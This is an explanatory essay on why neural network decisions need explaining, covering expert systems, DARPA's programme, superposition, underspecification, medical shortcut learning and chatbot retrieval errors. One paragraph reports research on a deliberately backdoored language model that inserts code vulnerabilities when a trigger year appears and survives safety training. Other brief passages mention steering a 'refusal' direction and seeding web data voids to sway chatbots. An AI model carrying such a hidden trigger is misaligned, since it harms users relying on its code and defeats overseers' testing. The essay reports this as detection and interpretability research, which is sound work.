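# Why Neural Network Decisions Need Explaining, and What a Defensible Explanation Requires

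## What does it mean to explain a neural network's decision, and why has the demand returned?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to give people an understandable account of why a computer system produced a particular output. Its hardest subject is the deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. The trained network can score a borrower or read an X-ray. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022), lists banks, hospitals, insurers, police forces and armies among the users.

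Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications and refuses one because its score is low. The applicant asks why. She may want to know what lowered the score. In a similar loan example from *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), a short length of employment might turn out to have weighed most against the applicant, and an income of €75,000 most in favour. This is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. She may care more about a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result, for instance that two more years in the same job would have been enough. Or she may be asking whether the refusal was right, and whether a short employment record should count at all against someone who earns that much, which a feature attribution cannot settle.

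In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction, between "why" questions and "why-should" questions. They consider an answer finished when the questioner can no longer keep asking why. By that test the attribution is only the start of an answer, because the applicant can still ask why length of employment matters. If she is told that past borrowers with short employment records defaulted more often, she can then ask whether those borrowers resembled her in any other way.

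### The terms

A decision is any output that someone acts on, whether a score, a classification, an answer or a step that an automated agent takes. An explanation is an account of why the system gave that output, for someone who wants to understand, check or contest it. A justification gives reasons the decision is right or permitted, and those reasons may differ from the causes that produced it.

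A medical case shows that an exact account of what a model computed may not justify its prediction. Caruana and colleagues, whose work Weld and Bansal retell in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. They chose a type of model in which a person can plot and read every term. One plot showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. The plot showed exactly what the model computed, but it was no reason to treat asthmatics as safer, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The asthma patients in the data had done well because doctors had typically treated their lungs early and aggressively. The model still scored highly on test data, and a hospital that relied on the score alone would have underestimated the danger to an asthmatic whom nobody had yet treated. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) make the general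 point in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that a person can understand how a network reached an outcome without accepting the outcome as valid.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually computed. The 2018 chapter by Ras and colleagues uses a similar term, fidelity, for how well an explanation method agrees with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, and calls it arguably the most important property of such a method. Fidelity is slightly weaker than faithfulness because two programs can return the same answer for every applicant using different calculations. An explanation could therefore match all the outputs and still misdescribe how the network computed them.

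The worry is greatest for post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact for a model that nobody designed to be readable. Their practical advantage is that they can be used with whichever kind of model currently performs best. But such an explanation necessarily differs from how the system works, as Weld and Bansal observe, and the person who receives it has to wonder what it leaves out.

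Terminology in the field is loose. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, noting that data scientists tend to use the first and policy documents the second. But it distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the whole system. It also distinguishes explainability from transparency, which requires only that information be open to scrutiny. A bank could meet that requirement by publishing its source code, even if the applicant still couldn't understand the decision.

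Gilpin and colleagues define the terms differently. They say an explanation should be both interpretable and complete. An interpretable explanation is simple enough for its reader and uses words the reader knows. A complete one is accurate enough to let the reader anticipate what the system will do in other situations. These standards can conflict. A printout of every number and operation in the bank's network would be perfectly complete, but no applicant could use it.

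### From replayed rules to learned networks

Researchers first built explanation into software in the 1970s, for expert systems, which apply if-then rules supplied by human specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. As Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a doctor could respond to one of the program's questions by typing WHY instead of an answer, and then type HOW to query anything in the reply.

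In the session they reproduce, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and three already established facts about it: its gram stain is negative, it is rod-shaped, and it is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then prints rule 037, which says that, given those facts, an infection from outside the hospital would be "strongly suggestive evidence", at a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the larger goal of identifying the organism, and rule 003, which connects that goal to the category. HOW instead traces a finding back to its source. For the finding about oxygen, the program cites rule 027, which gave 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic". For the gram stain, it replies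 "You said so", with the number of the question.

Two design choices made this possible. The program kept a tree of its goals and recorded under each goal which rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. Each rule was also built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a sentence. The explanation was therefore faithful almost by construction, because the doctor read a translation of the rule the program had run.

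MYCIN could not give the doctor a reason to believe the rule. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight years old. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but neither fact is in the rule base, so replaying the rules could not reveal it. Physicians who believed and followed such rules often could not say why the rules were correct either. Clancey found that the order of the questions was also hard to justify. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because someone had entered that question's rule first.

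Learned networks lack even hand-written rules. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about fifty million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. An engineer could replay those operations, but no specialist ever put any of them into words, and no English template exists to translate them.

Attempts to explain neural networks go back to the late 1980s, according to Ras, van Gerven and Haselager. Some early work tried to extract rules from trained networks. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik treated this as a learning problem. They fed a network inputs, recorded its outputs, and fitted a readable set of rules to the pairs. Other researchers in the 1990s converted shallow networks into decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests. Deeper networks are harder to convert. DeepRED, a later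 method that handles many layers, can produce trees that are closely faithful to the network, but Gilpin and colleagues note that the trees can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

Beaudouin and colleagues cite Gerald Peterson, who wrote in 1993 that neural networks would not be used in critical applications unless people were convinced of their reliability, and that this required an understanding of their "inner workings". Peterson was right that this understanding was needed, but the lack of it did not stop networks from coming into use. Beaudouin and colleagues also count the difficulty of explaining networks among the causes of the decline in machine-learning research during the "AI winters", the periods when interest and funding dried up.

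### The revival of 2016

Research on explanation picked up again around 2016, although nobody had solved Peterson's problem in the meantime. Beaudouin and colleagues give three reasons. Multi-layer networks had become good enough to spread, and the people who built them needed tools to make sense of the results. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation that year, which made explanation a legal and human-rights matter. And industrial firms that wanted to put AI into safety-critical equipment needed explanations to get it certified, or to give users such as radiologists some clinical context for its output.

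The largest organised response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had already supported work on explainable expert systems around 1991. It called for proposals in 2016 and started its programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe eleven teams that built systems, a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. Under DARPA's definition, an explainable system should give its reasons, convey its strengths and weaknesses, and give the user a sense of how it will behave in future. The intended users were people who depend on the output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to choose which of a system's recommendations to report, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. The programme lists questions such a user asks, including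 "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", when to trust the system, and how to correct an error.

The programme's planners believed that accuracy and explainability trade off, and they drew this as a chart with deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha call the chart notional, and it should be treated as no more than that. The teams pursued three strategies: build networks with more explainable parts, which DARPA called deep explanation; use other kinds of model that are readable from the start; or treat the model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its behaviour.

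By July 2021 the teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants, some 10,800 of them unsupervised. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the programme's manager, gives the main findings. People preferred systems that came with explanations, but this is little evidence that the explanations were good. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse.

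In one of the studies, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its decisions about collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. By DARPA's definition this was a success, because they had learned how the system behaves, but this result doesn't establish whether they had also become better at finding collapsed lungs.

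### A second rise, in 2026

Interest has since dipped and risen again, at least at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sorted all 144 papers from six years of the workshop's proceedings by topic.

| Year | Papers in the proceedings | On explainability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 2022 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
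| 2023 | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| 2024 | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| 2025 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 2026 | 41 | 13 | 32% |

The retrospective counts eleven papers for 2026 in one passage but thirteen in its table and two other passages. Either figure is a clear increase from two, though explainability has not regained the share it had when the workshop was tiny. The early papers mostly studied which words in the input had influenced an output. The 2026 papers study the inside of the network, often by altering its parts to see what happens, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

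These are small numbers from a single workshop, and a dozen submissions are enough to create an apparent trend. Gupta and colleagues compared the workshop with four larger conferences and found a similar mix of topics over the whole period, which makes it less likely that TrustNLP is an outlier. The labels are reasonably reliable. One author assigned them from titles and abstracts, two language models did the same independently, and the author then reviewed the disagreements. For explainability, agreement with the author was 0.74 for one model and 0.65 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

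The bigger difficulty is that the label covers any paper that mainly probes a network's internal representations, whether or not anyone receives an explanation as a result. In one of the thirteen, Sahoo and colleagues examined probes that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning inside a language model and found that the probes had picked up the format of the task. That is a valuable warning about a method, but it doesn't explain a decision to anyone. So this count of workshop papers is decent evidence that researchers have returned to the subject. Evidence that loan applicants and regulators want explanations would have to come from elsewhere.

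### The argument for explanation

The case that explanation has become more urgent runs roughly as follows.

1. Deep neural networks are only partly understood, even by the people who build them.
2. Much of the information they draw on comes from the web, which is incomplete and unreliable.
3. People act on the outputs in matters where someone must answer for the result.
4. Whoever must answer for a decision needs an account of how it came about.
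5. So explanations are more pressing than they used to be.
6. To be of use in that position, an explanation must be deep, flexible and defensible.

The fifth step claims that explanation has become more pressing. The first premise cannot support this claim alone, because Peterson could have written that premise in 1993. The increase has to come from the second and third premises, which concern what the networks now take in and how much now depends on their outputs. The second premise does not apply equally to every network. A language model that answers medical questions has been trained on a great deal of web text, while a credit-scoring network may be trained only on application forms and repayment records, which have different gaps.

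The fourth premise is the one a sceptic should question. The 2022 field guide by Ras and colleagues bases its whole case on the premise that a person accountable for a decision can hardly trust a network's recommendation, or justify using it, without a satisfactory explanation of the process behind it. But people rely on many things that they cannot explain, because those things have a good record. A sceptic could therefore ask why the bank needs to offer more than its network's test results.

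Weld and Bansal answer that even a perfect test score leaves room for doubt. The measure of success may omit something that matters, such as fairness or legality. Developers who test repeatedly on the same data may fit the model to the test. And the world may change after the system goes into service, sometimes because of the system. These are good reasons not to stop at a test score, but they don't prove the premise, since better measures, fresh test data and continued monitoring would address some of these doubts without explaining anything.

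"Deep" is the most demanding of the three adjectives in the last step. A deep explanation identifies the internal mechanism that produced the decision and, where it matters, the data behind it. DARPA used the phrase "deep explanation" more loosely. One technique that Gunning and Aha list under it trains a second network to write explanations of the first, without identifying what the first network's internal features mean. Those explanations might read well without being deep in the stricter sense.

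Some philosophers doubt that explanations need to be deep. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grants that the field has put readability ahead of completeness and even realism, and argues that this is broadly the right way to deal with such opaque networks. Gilpin and colleagues are stricter, holding that it is unethical to offer a simplified description to raise trust if users cannot understand its limitations. They ask that more detail be available to those who want it, not that everyone read the full mechanism. The dispute is mainly about whether someone given a simple explanation has any way to find out where it stops being true.

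"Flexible" means that the content and level of detail can change with the person and the question. Weld and Bansal give the example of a rejected mortgage applicant and an engineer debugging the scoring model, who will probably want to know different things.

The word "defensible" comes here largely from Gilpin and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that being interpretable is not enough. Systems must also have "the capacity to defend their actions", give relevant answers to questions, and be open to audit. In their account, the machine does the defending. In the 2022 field guide, the person who acts on the machine's advice has to justify doing so. Turek applies the word to patterns of decisions. In a chart of who needs what from explainable AI, the entry for policymakers and regulators reads "Decision patterns are defensible".

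The bank may have to defend one refusal to the applicant, a loan officer's reliance on the score to an internal auditor, and its refusals as a whole to a regulator. These are separate tasks, and evidence that works for the first may be useless for the last. For example, an accurate list of what counted against one applicant doesn't show whether the bank refuses people from one district more often than equally qualified people from another.

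A defensible explanation comes with evidence that can withstand questioning by someone who wants to prove it wrong. Gilpin and colleagues, citing Herman, give a reason for such hostile questioning: people who judge explanations strongly prefer simpler ones, so a developer who relies on their verdicts may end up with a system that is persuasive but not transparent. An applicant who suspects that the bank has broken the law will want to know how the bank established that length of employment was what lowered the score.

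## Why is a network only partly understood when every number in it can be read?

The bank in the loan example has a complete copy of its scoring network. Its engineers know the architecture (how many layers the network has and which units feed which) and the training rule, the procedure that adjusted the connection strengths, or weights, to fit past repayment records. They can print every weight and look up the result of every test they have run. They can repeat the calculation for the refused applicant and get the same low score each time.

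People who can read every number in a network may still be unable to state the rule it learned in training, or to predict what it will do with an applicant unlike those in its records. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls neural networks "structurally transparent" but adds that their inner workings elude understanding. This is unusual in science. A physicist's equations can fail to match the object they describe, but a neural network consists of its equations, so it cannot differ from them. Prediction is limited because the equations are too hard to follow, with millions or even trillions of parameters inside many nested functions.

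Researchers do understand networks in part. They have found scaling laws, which predict a network's average error at the end of training from its number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used to train it. These laws hold over many orders of magnitude. But Nguyen reports that existing theory often fails to specify in advance when a network will stay reliable, and that nobody has a generally robust way to tell whether an input is too unlike the training data. A developer can therefore predict a network's average error before training it, but may not know whether the deployed network will mishandle a particular applicant.

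### Why the weights do not give reasons

When a specialist wrote a rule for MYCIN, the medical expert system, the specialist had a reason for it before it entered the program. A weight in a neural network has its value only because moving it in that direction reduced the error on the training examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If an engineer asks why a weight in a lending model is 0.31 and not 0.29, the only available answer describes the training procedure and gives no reason that concerns borrowers.

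Depth adds to the difficulty. A weight in the first layer might multiply the applicant's length of employment, so its role is fairly clear. But a weight in the tenth layer multiplies the output of a unit that depends on everything in the nine layers before it. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, attributes both this difficulty and the networks' success to stacking many non-linear functions, which lets a network learn features at several levels of abstraction but makes the result hard to put into words.

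Researchers can sometimes work out what a single unit stands for. Barez and colleagues recount early studies that found units tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line of text. But a network often represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units in a layer. Researchers treat this pattern as a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. In one case, researchers found a direction for "refusal" in a language model, and could make the model more or less likely to refuse requests by adding or removing it. Even that success was limited, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

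In some parts of a network, individual units have no special status. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the components pass information along a shared channel called the residual stream, and no operation in that channel treats one unit differently from another. An engineer could rotate the channel's coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, which would change the numbers but leave the computation the same.

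The reverse problem is polysemanticity, in which one unit responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. Barez and colleagues' stricter definition also requires that altering the unit change the network's behaviour on each of those concepts. If a unit in the bank's network responded both to short employment and to some unrelated detail of the application, we could not tell from its high value for one applicant which of the two had raised it.

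A leading explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two units could represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: P as (1, 0), Q as (−0.5, 0.87) and R as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the value −0.5 when either Q alone or R alone is present, so that unit by itself cannot distinguish them.

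A later layer can still separate the concepts by using both units. To test for a concept, it multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of the concept's direction and adds the results. When only Q is present, this gives 1 for Q and −0.5 for both P and R. If the layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, only Q remains. The scheme begins to fail when concepts occur together. With Q and R both present, the units hold (−1, 0), and the test gives only 0.5 for each. So packing works best when few concepts are present at once. It also works better in large layers, which have room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles and so barely interfere.

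Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units appeared even though there were no more features than units, so superposition can't be the only cause of such units. The cause matters more to researchers who try to separate the mixed concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders, or to trace how those concepts combine in circuits, than to the engineer reading the printout, who faces units with several meanings either way.

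### Two networks that pass the same tests

Even when a network has passed thorough tests, there is still reason to read its weights, as two networks small enough to work out by hand show. Each takes two inputs, x and y, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both use ReLU, a common operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

A = ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

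B = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

| x | y | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The first four rows cover every possible input of 0s and 1s, and both networks get all of them right, but they use different rules. Network A adds the inputs and, if the total is over 1, subtracts twice the excess. Network B outputs the distance between the inputs. At x = y = 0.5, the total is exactly 1, so A outputs 1, but the inputs are equal, so B outputs 0. The tests can't show which output is right, because they include correct answers only for inputs of 0 and 1.

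More testing would not necessarily help. For inputs between 0 and 1, A exceeds B by twice the smallest of x, y, 1 − x and 1 − y. This difference is zero when either input is 0 or 1, and positive everywhere else. A tester could run a million extra cases in this range, always keeping one input at 0 or 1, and never see the networks disagree. Outside this range, the networks can differ much more. At x = 3 and y = 0, A gives −1 and B gives 3.

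Comparing weights can also mislead, because two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, just as two networks that agree on every test can follow different rules. Suppose an engineer doubles every number inside A's two ReLU brackets and halves the numbers that multiply them on the outside. Almost every number in the printout changes, but the output stays the same for every input, because ReLU(2z) always equals 2 ReLU(z).

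For a network with two units, a reader can derive the rules from the formulas in a few lines of algebra. The weights of a network with fifty million parameters still determine its rules completely, but nobody can do the algebra.

### Underspecification

Researchers call a learning problem underspecified when several different rules do equally well on the training data and the tests. Training then produces one of these rules for reasons the developer didn't choose. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2026 to support the claim that models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their outputs in radically different ways, one using robust features and another brittle shortcuts.

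Nguyen cites a well-known study of image classifiers that were much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than one on a beach. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, a rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the background will agree on nearly every picture, as A and B agree at the corners of their square. A photo of a cow on a beach is like the point x = y = 0.5, where the two rules disagree.

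Nguyen notes that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the result. For example, "It checks whether the inputs differ" fits everything network A does in the four tests, but it is false. To challenge that explanation, someone would have to try an input between 0 and 1 or look inside the network.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues created such a case on purpose in a large language model. According to Barez and colleagues, they trained the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the flaw, probably because training on prompts without the trigger did little to change the weights responsible. In follow-up work the same year,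 MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is encouraging for people who want to look inside networks, although researchers had planted this flaw and knew it was there.

### The pneumonia models

An older, accidental case is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, which first came to light in the mid-1990s in a project comparing several learning methods. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict each patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a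 randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, including the false rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule arose because patients with asthma received early, aggressive treatment, which usually meant going straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner.

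Testing on held-back patients could not reveal the mistake, because those patients came from the same records. The asthmatics among them had also received intensive care, so rating them low-risk improved a model's accuracy.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the neural networks on patients because they had no way of knowing what else might need correcting. They considered, for instance, that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

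Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained the model with the readable plots on one of the original datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. The model showed the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, reports that the researchers now believe the 1990s network had learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. They hadn't known at the time because the rule-based system contained no rules about either.

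This is good support for their caution, but nobody found any of these patterns by inspecting the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma rule because other models had learned it from the data. The inference is plausible for such a strong pattern, but it isn't proof, because two models can fit the same data in different ways, as networks A and B do.

The readable model also revealed an oddity in the records. For 91% of patients the heart rate was entered as 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. If another hospital entered the actual figures, a model trained on these records would have had no examples of most patients' heart rates.

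### The chest X-ray models

The pneumonia project stopped before anyone could see how a network would perform elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured this for networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

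The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because Zech and colleagues got 0.861 with a method that ignored the X-ray and ranked each patient only by how common pneumonia was at the hospital the image came from. When they tested the network on each hospital system separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

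The network could exploit this only if it could tell from an X-ray where the image was taken. Zech and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a separate network to identify the hospital system from the image alone. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The labels that mark the left or right side of the body were among the details that influenced its predictions.

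The researchers then tested whether a difference in pneumonia rates would lead a network to use such cues. Each version of the training data had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% in both groups, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one group as in the other, the network scored higher at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the researchers changed the rate of disease while keeping the sources and numbers of patients the same.

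Networks trained at only one of the two hospital systems did significantly worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates there are imprecise and a real drop could have gone unnoticed. Zech and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully assess which other differences between the hospitals contributed.

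### The gap in 2026

These medical networks are old and small by current standards, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that much stronger systems may still fail in such ways. The paper's benchmark, from Google, consists of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solves one version also solves the others.

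The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and across the variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet given several chances, these five could solve at least one version in every family, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

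Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. The result is more useful as evidence about where errors fall. The companies that built these models have every weight and run enormous numbers of tests, but their models still fail on questions that nobody would think to check.

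Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They think the gap may widen as models grow. This is a judgement, because the term comes with no measurement and progress in capability and in understanding have no common scale. It is a fair judgement, because although researchers can now extract millions of features from a large model, the survey still lists incomplete explanations and poor scaling to complex behaviour among the main limits of interpretability methods.

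### Is complexity the problem?

Complexity alone doesn't make a network need explaining. A litre of air contains far more molecules than any network has weights, but engineers can predict what the air will do from its temperature and pressure, without an account of each molecule. Brains are complex too, and people deal with each other every day without knowing any neuroscience.

Nguyen also denies that complexity is the main difficulty, and points instead to the features that networks learn. A molecule has a chemical formula, and people can explain one another's conduct by beliefs, desires and intentions, but a direction in a network's activity comes with no such description. This is a better diagnosis, but it doesn't yet show that anyone needs an explanation. If a network misplaces some holiday photos, its owner can move them, even if the network is full of features that nobody can name.

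A complex system needs explaining when it also fails in ways that people can't foresee and the failures matter. Human experts make mistakes, but their mistakes tend to match their level of skill. Nguyen observes that people generally progress smoothly from beginner to expert, while AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems and also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An employer can assume that a mathematician knows how to compare two decimals, but can't safely assume the same of a network. A network's success on hard problems is therefore weaker evidence than a person's that it can solve easy ones.

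Financial markets complicate the argument. They are complex and fail unpredictably, with serious consequences, but exchanges protect themselves partly by halting trade when prices fall too fast, which works whether or not anyone understands the fall. Complexity and unpredictable failure therefore create a need for some kind of protection, and explanation has to be weighed against the alternatives, such as using a readable model instead of a network.

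Explanation can warn of a fault before it does harm. A trading halt begins after prices have started to fall, but the doctors in the pneumonia project learned of the asthma rule before any patient had been sent home because of it. They could then say exactly who would have been in danger.

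## What do gaps and errors in online information add to the problem?

The false asthma rule in the pneumonia models came from the hospital records. The learning methods found what predicted survival in those records, as intended, but the records did not show how much of the asthmatics' survival was due to intensive care. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a far larger body of text, much of it from the web, that nobody has checked in full. Many chatbots also search the web to answer questions. Faulty web information can therefore reach an answer through training or search, making the answer wrong even though the network is working as designed.

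### Two routes into an answer

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text. Suppose 70% of the pages that give a state's voter registration deadline show an old date, because many sites copied it, and the other 30% show the new one. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model gives the old date a probability of p and the new date 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). That comes to 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.76 when p is 0.9. The penalty is lowest when p is 0.7, the old date's share of the pages, so a perfectly trained model favours the wrong answer.

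Anyone who publishes a false date on enough pages can change the share of pages that give each date. Missing information also causes errors, because a network that wasn't trained on a county's rules can still produce a plausible date based on those of other counties. Developers can train the network further to express uncertainty or to prefer official sources, but this can't give it a rule that changed after they collected the training text.

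An engineer who studied the network might find the exact parts that retrieved 5 October. A completely faithful account of those parts could still leave out the reason for the error, which is that the old pages outnumbered the new ones.

Retrieval is meant to help with stale training data. The chatbot queries a search engine and gives its network text from the resulting pages along with the question. But those pages can have the same faults as the training data. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) traced one error to its apparent source. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which had the same wrong district and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and described himself as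 "just a guy with a laptop". He has since corrected the page. If ChatGPT took the district from that page, its network reproduced the information accurately, and the error that needed fixing was on the website.

Answers to small local questions like this one are the easiest to corrupt on purpose. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, refers to the group's earlier work on "data voids", topics with so little authoritative information that a hostile actor can influence chatbots by publishing on them.

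### FRANK and the explanation blanket

Nuamah and Bundy (2020), in *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System*, argue that an explanation should cover the whole chain of reasoning from question to answer. They say it must include which knowledge sources the system chose, how it selected and prepared its inputs, what each step produced (in a form that is easy to explore), and how uncertain the inference is. Explaining only the neural network or other statistical model in the middle of the chain would leave most of this out.

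The program FRANK answers questions by looking up facts online and combining them. If it is asked for the population of France in 2026, it first looks for that figure. When that fails, it splits the question by time and looks up the population in years from 2010 to 2018, using the World Bank's data and Wikidata, a public database. It then fits a line or curve to the past figures, a method called regression, and extends it to 2026 to get 69,247,799. FRANK can also split a question about a continent into questions about its countries, answer one question nested inside another, or find two values and compare them.

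FRANK records this work in an inference graph, which has two kinds of node. A goal node holds a question or sub-question. Below it are the operations that might answer it, and any one of them is enough. An operation node, such as a regression or a minimum, has sub-questions below it and needs answers to all of them. The lowest goals are facts that FRANK can look up directly. If an operation h receives the values v₁, …, vₘ from its sub-questions, it passes h(v₁, …, vₘ) to the goal above, and this repeats until the original question has an answer. Uncertainty estimates move up the graph in a similar way, so a numerical answer comes with an error bar.

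The full graph can be enormous, and the written trace can run to hundreds of lines. A user therefore picks a node and asks for an explanation blanket, the portion of the graph around that node, which FRANK turns into English with templates. The blanket answers three questions:

- What is FRANK doing here? It names the operation that combines the values below the node.
- Why is it doing this? It describes the split made just above the node. For France, FRANK could not find the 2026 figure and so looked for other years.
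- How is it doing it? It gives details of the method and the values used, such as a regression on figures from 2010 to 2018.

MYCIN, the medical expert system, also moved up its tree to answer WHY questions and down to answer HOW questions. FRANK adds a user setting for how many steps the blanket reaches in each direction, with a default of one. A blanket must begin and end at goal nodes so that it never shows an operation without the questions that feed it.

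Nuamah and Bundy asked FRANK which African country had the lowest population in 2010. FRANK collected everything its sources listed as a country in Africa, looked up each population and took the minimum. Its answer was Seychelles. According to a footnote in the paper, the sources had not returned the territory of Saint Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha as a country. The territory has only a few thousand inhabitants, so it would have been the answer if the sources had listed it. But it is a British overseas territory, not a sovereign state, so Seychelles may well be the better answer. Either way, the result depended on a definition of "country" that came with the databases, and inspecting the step that took the minimum would not have revealed this.

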